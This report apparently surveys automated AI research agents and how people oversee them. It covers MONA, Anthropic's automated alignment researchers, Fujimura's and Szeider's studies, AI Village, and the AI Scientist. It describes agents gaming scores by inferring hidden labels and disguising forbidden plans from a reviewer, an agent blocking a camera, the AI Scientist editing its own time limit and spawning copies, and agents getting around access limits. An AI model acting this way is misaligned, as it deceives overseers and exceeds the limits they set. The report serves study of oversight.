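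The new system uses a program called kkanbu, which stores one researcher's values, opinions and patterns of reasoning as a network of linked statements. Other agents query it about what to search for in the literature, which experiment to run, what to analyse in the results and which analysis tools to keep. It finds the relevant statements and replies in the researcher's voice, with a confidence score. Before each experiment, the system must also record a prediction and the result that would disprove it, and it can't change either afterwards.

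Zhang and colleagues ran the system across 11 lines of research, once with kkanbu and once without. Neither version got stuck on small improvements, and both disproved about three quarters of their own hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues credit the fixed predictions and the rest of the system's structure with keeping it on track. The best trained robot controller came from the version without kkanbu.

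The stored preferences changed the direction of the research. Only the version with kkanbu explored ways for a controller to adapt while in use, without further training. It also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the other version often had to rediscover them. This was one comparison with one researcher's preferences, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

With kkanbu, the researcher sets the direction in advance. This saves time and lets people inspect the preferences that guide the work. But kkanbu writes the experiment proposal itself, and another agent copies it into the plan word for word, so no person has to approve it. If a situation arises that the researcher never considered, kkanbu has to predict what the researcher would want. Someone would have to compare a sample of its answers with the researcher's own to measure how often it predicts correctly.

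### Rewarding approval instead of distant results

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more general version of this idea in 2014. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It doesn't have to ask first, because it acts on predicted approval. It also has no separate goal that more resources would serve. If it expects the overseer to object to using another laboratory's machine, it has no reason to use the machine, even if that would allow many more experiments.

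In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a related idea into a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ the discount rate. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's judgment, made at the time, of how useful the step is likely to be:

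r₀ + a₀

The earlier planner could complete 18 experiments instead of 10 by first getting a second machine. Ordinary training with a discount rate close to 1 would reward that choice, so the planner would learn to get the machine whether or not anybody approved. Under MONA, by contrast, running an experiment earns one point immediately and getting the machine earns none. The planner learns to get the machine only if the overseer's approval for that step is more than one point higher than for running an experiment. The overseer can still look far ahead, but the planner gets no credit for a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

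Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks in which an early step can make later cheating possible. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests that a faulty program could pass, while MONA avoided this. In another, a simulated agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera that would end the task after one box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

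Under MONA, an agent can't learn a useful strategy from its results if the overseer fails to see the value of the early steps. In research, those may be the strategies that people most want an AI to find. MONA also doesn't address cheating within a single step. A research agent could still write a proposal that sounds better than it is, and training on approval would reward that.

Both approaches rely on the overseer's judgment, and the researchers in TASTE agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Christiano answers that overseers can use AI assistants to help evaluate each action. On current evidence, that help would be more useful for judging an experiment on a fixed question, as in TasteVal, than for deciding which research proposal should go ahead.

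## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: a fixed problem and a free choice of method

Anthropic has let research agents choose their own experiments on a fixed problem, with no person approving each one. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that worked for five days on one problem in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One team of nine got hints from people about where to start and another got none, so the experiment also tested what a small amount of human direction adds.

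### One problem and one score

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they can't judge reliably. Researchers study this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by using a weak AI model to teach a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. Ideally, the strong model learns the task without copying the mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, the task was to say which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion.

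The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (A − W) / (S − W)

W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and A is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher with the method being tested. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the student to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

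In Anthropic's comparison, two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing and model use.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the technical setup in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Each agent had its own workspace, tools for training models, and code for methods that people had already tried. The agents shared findings on a forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server to get a score, which it could do as often as it liked.

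The comparison with people favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could start from that work and invent new ones. The agents could check their scores without limit, so some of the 0.97 may come from keeping methods that happened to do well on that particular test. It can't all be luck, because the same method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task after the researchers adjusted only its settings. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

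Some of the agents' ideas worked even though Wen and colleagues had expected them to fail. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best matched how the strong model grouped similar texts, and it scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues say the method was unlike anything they would have thought of, but they could understand it. They also say checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

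### What nine vague hints added

Each agent in the directed team got a different research direction, which was short and deliberately vague. One direction was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model already knows without using labels (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). Another was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a third was to change how much weight each training example received. The undirected team worked on the same problem without these directions.

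The directed team, which had nine hints, improved faster and finished higher. Anthropic puts the undirected team's result at almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. That is a gain of up to 0.46 over the baseline, and the directed team finished at least 0.28 above the undirected team.

To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and measured the entropy of their distribution. If nine agents each work in a different family, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and the other three each work in a different family, it falls to 1.4 bits. If all nine work in the same family, it is zero. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

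The people who wrote the hints only had to suggest different directions, without knowing which would succeed. This is a much smaller contribution than research taste, which the TASTE benchmark tries to measure. Wen and colleagues are themselves unsure whether the problem called for taste or "just diversity". A program that assigned each agent a family at random might have done as well, but they don't report trying one. They also ran only one team of each kind, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

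Agents made much less progress when they were given more detailed instructions. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to work from. Many of the ideas again clustered around self-training. Others sounded sensible but failed in practice, and an agent committed to one of them wasted computing time that it would otherwise have redirected after the first bad result. Since Claude wrote these ideas, the test is weak evidence about how well specific ideas from human experts would have worked.

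A fixed workflow also hurt the agents' research. When they had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a brief check and then train in full, they rushed into compute-heavy training before testing the assumption behind the idea. Without the workflow, they first tested the assumption with a small experiment. These observations come from development runs that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale.

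Unlike the program search in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, an agent working this way can find out why a method failed. If the training settings were unstable, it can discover this from the training log, correct the settings and run the method again, whereas a search guided only by scores might abandon the whole approach. It can also plan further ahead than evolutionary search usually does, for example by spending an hour on a test that won't raise the score but will help it choose the next ten experiments.

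### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out some of the hidden labels by changing a prediction and seeing how the score moved.

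None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed very few, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and still used the same tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

Recovering the hidden labels is a small case of resource seeking. The researchers had withheld the labels, and the agents obtained them because they were useful for the score. A fixed score and a server that leaked information were enough to produce this behavior, even though the agents had no open-ended goal and did not choose the question.

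Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within random variation. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it was a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. The result therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done on a large model. The researchers tried only one simple way of drawing out the large model's judgments, and they suspect it was too crude. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data used to develop them.

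### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from one problem to ten. Each was a known fault in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent could work for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each method it tried.

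The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what percentage of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score was closed by a method, then took the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, well below the ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

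According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods that the researchers chose partly for their results on that benchmark also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the people couldn't test or revise their proposals, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both passed the ability check and scored above zero, and a few trial runs might have fixed some of those proposals. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

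Anthropic's most striking result is on deception, where it reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance and people closed 20%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 85% averages the agents' final results over several runs, whereas the 20% averages the proposals of six people. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, the agents' advantage is only 20%. Those two methods shared a central idea, training the model to give the honest answer it would have given without pressure to lie.

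### Human direction tested again

In the August study, starting from a human researcher's proposal made no clear difference to the agents' scores. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began with such a proposal with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a proposal had to start with it but could abandon it after a fair trial.

The researchers then tested variety directly, on the jailbreak problem. Some teams of five agents got no human proposal, some shared one, and some got five different ones. Over seven runs of each kind, the teams with no proposal finished slightly ahead, but the difference could have been due to chance. Five different proposals made the early ideas more varied, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared proposal, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds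 of team were near 0.4 bits, so nearly all the agents were using the same family of methods.

Several things could explain why hints helped in April but not in August. The August agents ran on a newer model. They also started with detailed proposals, which may do less to keep a team's approaches varied than a vague direction that an agent can interpret in many ways. Variety may also have mattered less for these faults, since the teams that explored more widely didn't score higher. The April result is also the weaker of the two, because it rests on one team of each kind.

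The August agents relied heavily on published work by human researchers, which four other agents surveyed before each run. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one approach that built on a published technique. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents read the same literature whether or not they were given a human proposal, so the experiment tests who should pick the starting point, not whether human ideas help.

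Software can also widen a search. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it found too predictable. The winning methods were more novel and scored at least as well as those from the ordinary runs. Results were mixed in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. The novel method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse than its ordinary equivalent.

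The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of direction. In one test, agents tried to protect a model against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material it processes, and the researchers scored them on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the check for such refusals scored 22. Without that check, the agents would have delivered a model that looked safer partly because it refused more harmless requests.

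The agents did better on a large model when they could work on it directly. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. Its best attempt closed 65% of the distance on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic's full training has to cover many things that the audit didn't measure, so the small gap doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 could have replaced that training.

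### What the agents decided

The agents had a free hand with methods and experiments, but people kept most of the other decisions.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Area and question | People |
| Starting direction | People in the directed April team and the August comparison runs; otherwise the agents |
| Methods and experiments | The agents, though in August an AI monitor had to approve the code first |
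| Budget | People set the limits and the agents divided their time within them |
| What counts as success | People |
| When to stop | In August, people set the time limit, and a run could end sooner if its score stopped improving |
| What to report | The agents told each other what they had found; people decided which results to trust and publish |

The agents worked at about level 3 on King's scale, since they chose and ran experiments within a fixed question. Clark saw proposing directions as the only meaningful role left to people in the April experiment, and the August results suggest that agents can already do this on some well-defined problems. But people had also picked the problem, built the tests and caught the cheating, and the agents' results would have been worth little without that work. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck.

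Both studies used problems that a computer can score, but many alignment problems can't be scored that way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automating the rest could lead researchers to believe that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Reading the agents' work is a limited safeguard. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each of its runs produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and that researchers who looked through the logs often formed the wrong impression.

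Both studies show little sign of a goal beyond the task. In August, another AI model read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In the others, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Misleading a reviewer is serious, but here it served the assigned goal of a higher score. Neither study reports an agent trying to get more computing power, extend its run or change the problem.

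That is weaker evidence than it may seem. The monitor's list of offences covered ways of inflating the score, so it might not have flagged an agent seeking more computing power. The agents also had less reason to seek it than a system with an endless agenda would. In April the score couldn't go above 1, and the best team was already at 0.97. In August each attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent knew of its earlier attempts only from a notes file that people could read.

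## Agents that formulate their own research question

Anthropic's agents could try any method, but people had picked the problems. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University in Japan also let an AI choose the problem. Fujimura named a broad area in a sentence or two, and a research agent then wrote candidate questions, chose one, carried out the study on a laptop and wrote the paper.

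With earlier systems such as The AI Scientist, people chose both the research area and which finished papers to show. Fujimura still chose the area but did not select which papers to show. Every run counted once its start message was sent, so nobody could drop the runs that produced dull questions.

### How a run works

Four AI agents take part in a run:

- a management agent (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) fills in the instructions, starts the research session and restarts it after interruptions with fixed messages
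- a research agent (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol) formulates the question, does the study and writes the paper
- a critic (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) comments once on the research agent's top five questions
- a reviewer (Claude Opus 5.5 again) reruns the finished analysis from its records and writes a review

The research agent has 12 hours to produce a draft and 2 more hours to respond to the review, not counting time when the AI provider's usage limits stop its work. It may store up to 10 gibibytes of data, run two experiments at once for up to 30 minutes each, and spend up to $20 on the critic.

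To find a question, the agent first writes down the three ideas it produces most readily and marks them as obvious. It then lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, and looks for fields outside computer science where each would let somebody make a judgment they couldn't make before. It uses these to write at least twelve more questions.

The agent puts each question through six checks. It must revise or discard a question if the new technology plays no real part in it, if somebody has already applied such a technology to the problem, if the answer follows from definitions, or if there are no public data to check the AI's judgments against. It must discard a question outright if it can't access the technology, or if no possible answer would change anyone's decision.

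The agent scores each candidate question from 1 to 5 on seven qualities and picks the one with the highest total on five of them: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. A question marked as obvious can score at most 2 for non-obviousness, so its total can't exceed 22 out of 25. Feasibility doesn't count towards the total, but the agent has to narrow any question that scores 2 or less on it.

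The agent assigns the scores itself, and no software enforces the checks. But Fujimura wrote the standard the agent applies, and so still indirectly helped set the problem.

### What a sentence about the area changed

Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs and rewrote the instructions between them. The part of the instructions about the research area had the most visible effect, as these seven runs show.

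| Run | Instructions about the area | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | None | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A version of the birthday problem in probability |
| 004 | Computer science, with credit for "AI-era problems" | 9 of 16 on AI or tools for AI agents | Silent errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 006 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 on the behaviour of AI models or on research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
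| 009 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Ranking in document retrieval |
| 010 | Same as run 009 | 9 of 15 on computer systems | Savings from stored results in computing workflows |
| 011 | No field, but a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, in drinking water |
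| 013 | Same hint, starting from recent technologies | 15 of 15 on societal problems | Machine translation of Japan's new weather warnings |

The best comparison is between runs 010 and 011, which used the same model in the same environment. In run 011, Fujimura replaced the field with a one-sentence hint, and none of that run's candidates matched any from the previous two runs. But Fujimura also changed other things, including the intended readers, and never tested removing the field without adding the hint. The agent in run 011 therefore had a different area to work in rather than more freedom.

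Within the area, the candidates differed by model. In run 013, Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data, perhaps because its instructions were in Japanese. GPT-6.1 Sol also had Japanese instructions, but none of its candidates used Japanese data.

In run 010, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching (keeping results for reuse) or removing duplicate data. The instructions had limited the agent's storage and computing time, and Fujimura thinks the agent took its topics from these working conditions. The next version of the instructions prohibited choosing topics this way.

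An agent doesn't obtain storage by studying how to save it. But if a long-running system kept choosing questions whose answers would help it work, it could build up a large advantage through research that looked ordinary. Nothing in run 010 suggests such a plan. Language models tend to write about whatever is in their prompt, caching is a standard topic in computer science, and the agent had no later run in which to use what it learned.

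### Five runs and 77 candidates

After the 13 development runs, Fujimura translated the instructions into English, ran a pilot, froze the system and registered a plan for the runs to be reported. All five of those runs produced a finished paper.

| Run | Question | Answer | Working time before the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 014 | Can yearly satellite data pick out one-year changes in US tree cover? | The corrections it tested gave no consistent improvement | 9.2 hours |
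| 015 | How much do temperature forecasts for single places reveal about several places being hot at once? | They leave a wide range of possibilities, which one extra summary figure narrows | 11.7 hours |
| 016 | Which places should surveyors sample to measure changes in the diversity of Swiss crops? | Revisiting the same places beat choosing new ones, but predicting no change was better still | 9.9 hours |
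| 017 | Where should a mapping program get its training examples if it is to find small US wetlands? | Satellite summaries found more wetlands than seasonal images did in the planned test, but not reliably elsewhere | 6.5 hours |
| 018 | Do satellite data help to match wetlands that have similar water patterns? | Not established | 11.7 hours |

The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, and none was about AI. Their choices were much less varied. Four of the five studies used yearly numerical summaries of satellite images. One set of these summaries, AlphaEarth, and the weather model GenCast were on the agent's list of technologies in all five runs. The first "obvious" idea was about heat in every run. The last two studies used the same inventory of US wetlands.

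Fujimura kept the runs apart, so the agents weren't copying one another. The procedure required a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check them against, and few technologies have both. The model may also have contributed, but all five runs used the same one. If many laboratories gave one model similar instructions, they might duplicate a few studies while each thought it had an independent researcher.

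The critic made 119 points over the five runs, and the research agent accepted about three quarters of them at least in part. None changed the agent's choice of question, partly because the rules forbade it to adopt or reject a question based on the critic's rankings or suggestions for new topics. The critic did improve the studies. In run 016, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method with the same computer-made map, so the map's errors would have affected both steps. After the critique, it used farmers' crop declarations.

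The reviewer reproduced the numbers in every first draft, and most of its objections were about interpretation. In the worst case, run 018, randomly shuffled satellite data had produced changes as large as the real data did, which suggests that the apparent benefit was noise. The agent had written a rule for this situation before it saw the results, but it reported the benefit in its abstract without applying the rule. It corrected the claim after the review. An agent that decides what to report therefore needs checking even when its calculations are right.

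Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then reviewed each final paper twice. Their average overall scores were 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They mostly rated the papers as good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop, but not for the main programme of a leading conference. Novelty scores averaged 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5, well below the scores for correctness. Nineteen of the 20 reviews rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. This fits Hall and Myers's finding that models design good studies more readily than they choose good questions.

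All these judges are AI models, and Fujimura hasn't yet done a planned human evaluation. Fujimura, the sole author, used one research model for the reported runs and didn't remove the critic or any other part to measure its effect. Claude Opus 5.5 managed the runs and, under Fujimura's direction, drafted the paper.

The registered plan was for five runs after the pilot. After seeing three of the results, Fujimura counted the pilot as one of the five and cancelled the fifth run, and the paper discloses this. The change weakens the claim that five runs out of five succeeded, since the cancelled run might have failed. It matters less for the findings about what the agents chose to study, because the same datasets kept turning up in the runs that followed the original plan.

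### Agents with no task at all

A year earlier, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, went further and gave agents no research area. Szeider told each agent in its instructions that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent worked in cycles, and its last message in each cycle became a private note to itself in the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply.

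Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent did something close to ordinary research. It started from the way ants find routes by following scent trails, and proposed a "negative" scent to steer a search program away from bad routes. Over the following cycles, it worked out the mathematics, wrote a simulation and found four faults in its own code.

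A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its notes instead, concluded that it couldn't predict itself in such detail, and planned a test with broader categories. The Opus agents spent their cycles on identity, consciousness and paradoxes.

The agents' choices depended on the model. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have a trained bias towards completing tasks, so they invent a task when nobody supplies one. Low temperature may partly explain the consistency. All the models ran at a low setting, which makes a model stick closely to its most likely next word, so repeated runs from the same prompt tend to be alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 had the lowest setting and still produced all three patterns.

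The prompt also invited the agent to think about its own nature by describing it as designed for "continuous exploration" and telling it that it existed in cycles. In run 010 of Fujimura's study, an agent with limited storage wrote questions about storage, and the agent's described situation may have similarly influenced its questions here.

### A laboratory that tests its own hypotheses

In neither study could an agent act on the physical world. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that sends its hypotheses to yeast-growing robots. The paper's senior author is Ross King, who built Adam.

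A logic program searches about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns. It found, for example, that cells with poor resistance to lithium tend to contain less of the amino acid arginine. A statistical model then links the patterns to measured levels of amino acids and weights each link. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, and the system prioritises those with the highest weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafts several plans for an experiment and picks one. After a person has checked the plan for safety, GPT-4o turns it into instructions for robots, which mix the chemicals, grow the yeast for 20 hours and measure its growth and chemical contents.

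Brunnsåker and colleagues report on nine hypotheses. For three of them, yeast growth changed in the predicted direction and a control suggested that the effect was specific to the substance. For example, arginine made caffeine more harmful to the yeast. One of the nine needed no new experiment because the system's database already held data against it.

Another hypothesis grew out of an earlier result. After an experiment with formic acid contradicted the prediction, a statistical model ranked the chemicals in the treated cells by how well they predicted growth. The next hypothesis concerned aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock, which did partly protect the yeast from formic acid.

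*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), Chalmers' announcement of the work, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the AI could identify promising biological questions. In the same article, King says that people remain essential for defining research priorities. Both statements hold, because nearly all the questions are about whether adding a particular nutrient changes how well yeast withstands a particular stress. People chose yeast, the databases and this form of hypothesis, and excluded anything the laboratory couldn't act on.

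People also limit the system's resources through the equipment, the stock of chemicals and the 20-hour limit on each culture. The published workflow has no step for judging whether another experiment would be worth the resources. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest later adding economic and information-based measures to help the system choose. Other researchers have begun to test such decisions in simulation. The British research agency ARIA (2026) gave its AI scientist, Albert, a virtual laboratory with 40 base compounds and charged it for every experiment, so Albert had to decide when to stop.

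The yeast system can therefore do more in the world than Fujimura's agent but has much less control over its research question. It is still at about level 3 on King's scale. Fujimura's agent comes closer to level 4, at least for the half day that it runs.

### How long the agendas lasted

An open-ended goal should outlast any one project. In Fujimura's study it couldn't, because each run began afresh and the instructions forbade the agent to read earlier ones. Five separate sessions started from the same instructions, and four of them reached similar topics, so someone who saw only the finished papers might mistakenly think that one researcher had a lasting interest in satellite maps.

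Memory alone doesn't produce a research programme either. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a file for notes between runs and told it to set its own tasks. The model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for prime or square numbers, all common exercises in models' training text. When it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect didn't last long.

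That was a weak model even in 2025. Stronger ones have kept self-chosen projects going for days in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village has grown to 27 agents that work eight hours a day on goals lasting one to three weeks, and every few weeks they are allowed to choose their own goals.

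AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes one such week in February. Several agents built a timeline of the village's history and expanded it from 276 to 487 events in two days. Others wrote a handbook on running the village, and one wrote 52 essays in a day, most of them about how groups of agents work together. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes an earlier free week, in which two agents compiled long lists of supposed faults in their computers until a member of staff explained that most were the agents' own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both accounts, which carry a warning about possible errors, but they clearly show agents drawn to projects about their own surroundings.

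The staff ended these agendas at the start of the December week by asking the agents not to continue their previous goal and to record this in their memories. Nobody has tested whether the agents would have kept a project going for months if allowed to continue.

### Did any agent seek more resources?

There is very little sign of resource seeking. In Fujimura's five runs, the agents made no requests for permission and used 49 of the 60 hours they had for their drafts. In run 017, the draft was ready five and a half hours early. The first development run, which had no assigned research area and a three-hour limit, took 12 minutes.

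In three of the reported runs, however, the agent extended its own deadline. After software condensed the long conversation, the agent mistook a restart message it had already answered for a new one. The extra time was at most 260 seconds, about 0.6% of the 12 hours, and in run 018 the agent noticed the mistake and withdrew the extension. This looks like a memory error rather than an attempt to gain time. Fujimura could tell because the management agent kept separate records. An agent that held the only copy of its own deadline would be harder to check.

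The lack of requests is limited evidence about the agents' motives, because their instructions were to drop any question that needed something they couldn't get. In run 018, the second-best candidate question was whether software that separates sounds would preserve faint bird calls. The agent couldn't get access to the model it needed, so it abandoned the question. Choosing its own question reduced the agent's need for resources, as it could for the planner with one machine.

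The short time horizon has a similar effect. Some candidates failed because the data required access approval. If approval takes two days, it is useless to an agent that has to finish in 12 hours, though an agent with a year would have good reason to apply.

Szeider reports that none of the 18 agents asked for new abilities or tried to continue past the end of its run. The most telling case is the o3 agent, which had written a simulation it couldn't run. It could have asked the operator for a way to run it, but instead it reasoned through the code to look for faults. The agents had only ten cycles, a memory and a message tool, which left little room for anything more ambitious, and the models were from 2025.

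The yeast system could obviously have used the compounds that ranked above aminoadipate but weren't in stock. It used the highest-ranked compound available and had no means of ordering others.

The AI Village comes closest to an exception. According to AI Digest, the code-sharing site GitHub was hiding work by two of the agents from the public, and other agents republished it from their own accounts. They got around a limit on access to finish a project they had chosen themselves. But they used accounts they already had, and the project was a timeline of the village's history.

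## Two AI agents that took more time or computing power than they were given

The agents in Fujimura's and Szeider's studies were largely free to choose their projects and almost never sought extra resources. In two better-known cases, agents with less freedom took or tried to get more than they were given. In 2024, a research agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to extend the time limit on its own experiments. In December 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency.

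### The AI Scientist and its time limit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that writes machine-learning papers. People gave it a research area and a template, which was a small working program such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. The system then chose the specific questions and experiments itself. It generated about 50 ideas for each area, rated them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discarded any that were too close to published work. For each remaining idea, it ran up to five experiments, revising its plan after each result, and wrote up the findings, at a cost of about $15 per paper.

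Each experiment had a two-hour time limit. If an experiment failed or ran out of time, the system sent the error to its coding assistant, which could revise the code and try again up to four times. Sometimes the assistant responded to a time-out by editing the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, shows one edit that changed the limit from two hours to four. Chris Lu, the lead author of the 2024 paper, told the technology news site The Stack that the attempts to extend the limit had failed.

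In another run, the AI added a command that made its experiment launch a new copy of itself, and each copy launched another until a person had to intervene. Lu described this as another way around the time limit, though it only caused a crash. The AI also once filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving a copy of its model after every training update, which looks like simple wastefulness.

Lu and colleagues concluded that an AI bypassing its experimenters' limits could matter for safety. They wrote that their software had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separated the experiments from the rest of the computer. They advised other users to run it in a closed-off environment with restricted internet access and a cap on storage. When the developers retold the story for Dharna and colleagues two years later, they described the original environment as a controlled sandbox. The 2024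 description is probably more accurate, because the advice would have been unnecessary if the experiments had already run in a strict sandbox.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which worked without a template. The team gave it the theme of a scientific workshop, and it wrote about 40 ideas. The team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best paper from each. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. This version had a limit of one hour for each experiment and 15 hours for each paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, covers both versions and gives similar limits for single experiments, but its main text doesn't discuss the earlier attempts to change them.

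A time limit works only if the agent can't edit it. *AutoResearchClaw*, a later system from other researchers, is closer to what Lu and colleagues recommended. It runs each experiment in a temporary container with fixed memory and a time limit, usually five to ten minutes, and disconnects the network before the experiment starts. It also checks the code beforehand for forbidden commands, including ones that start other programs.

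### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

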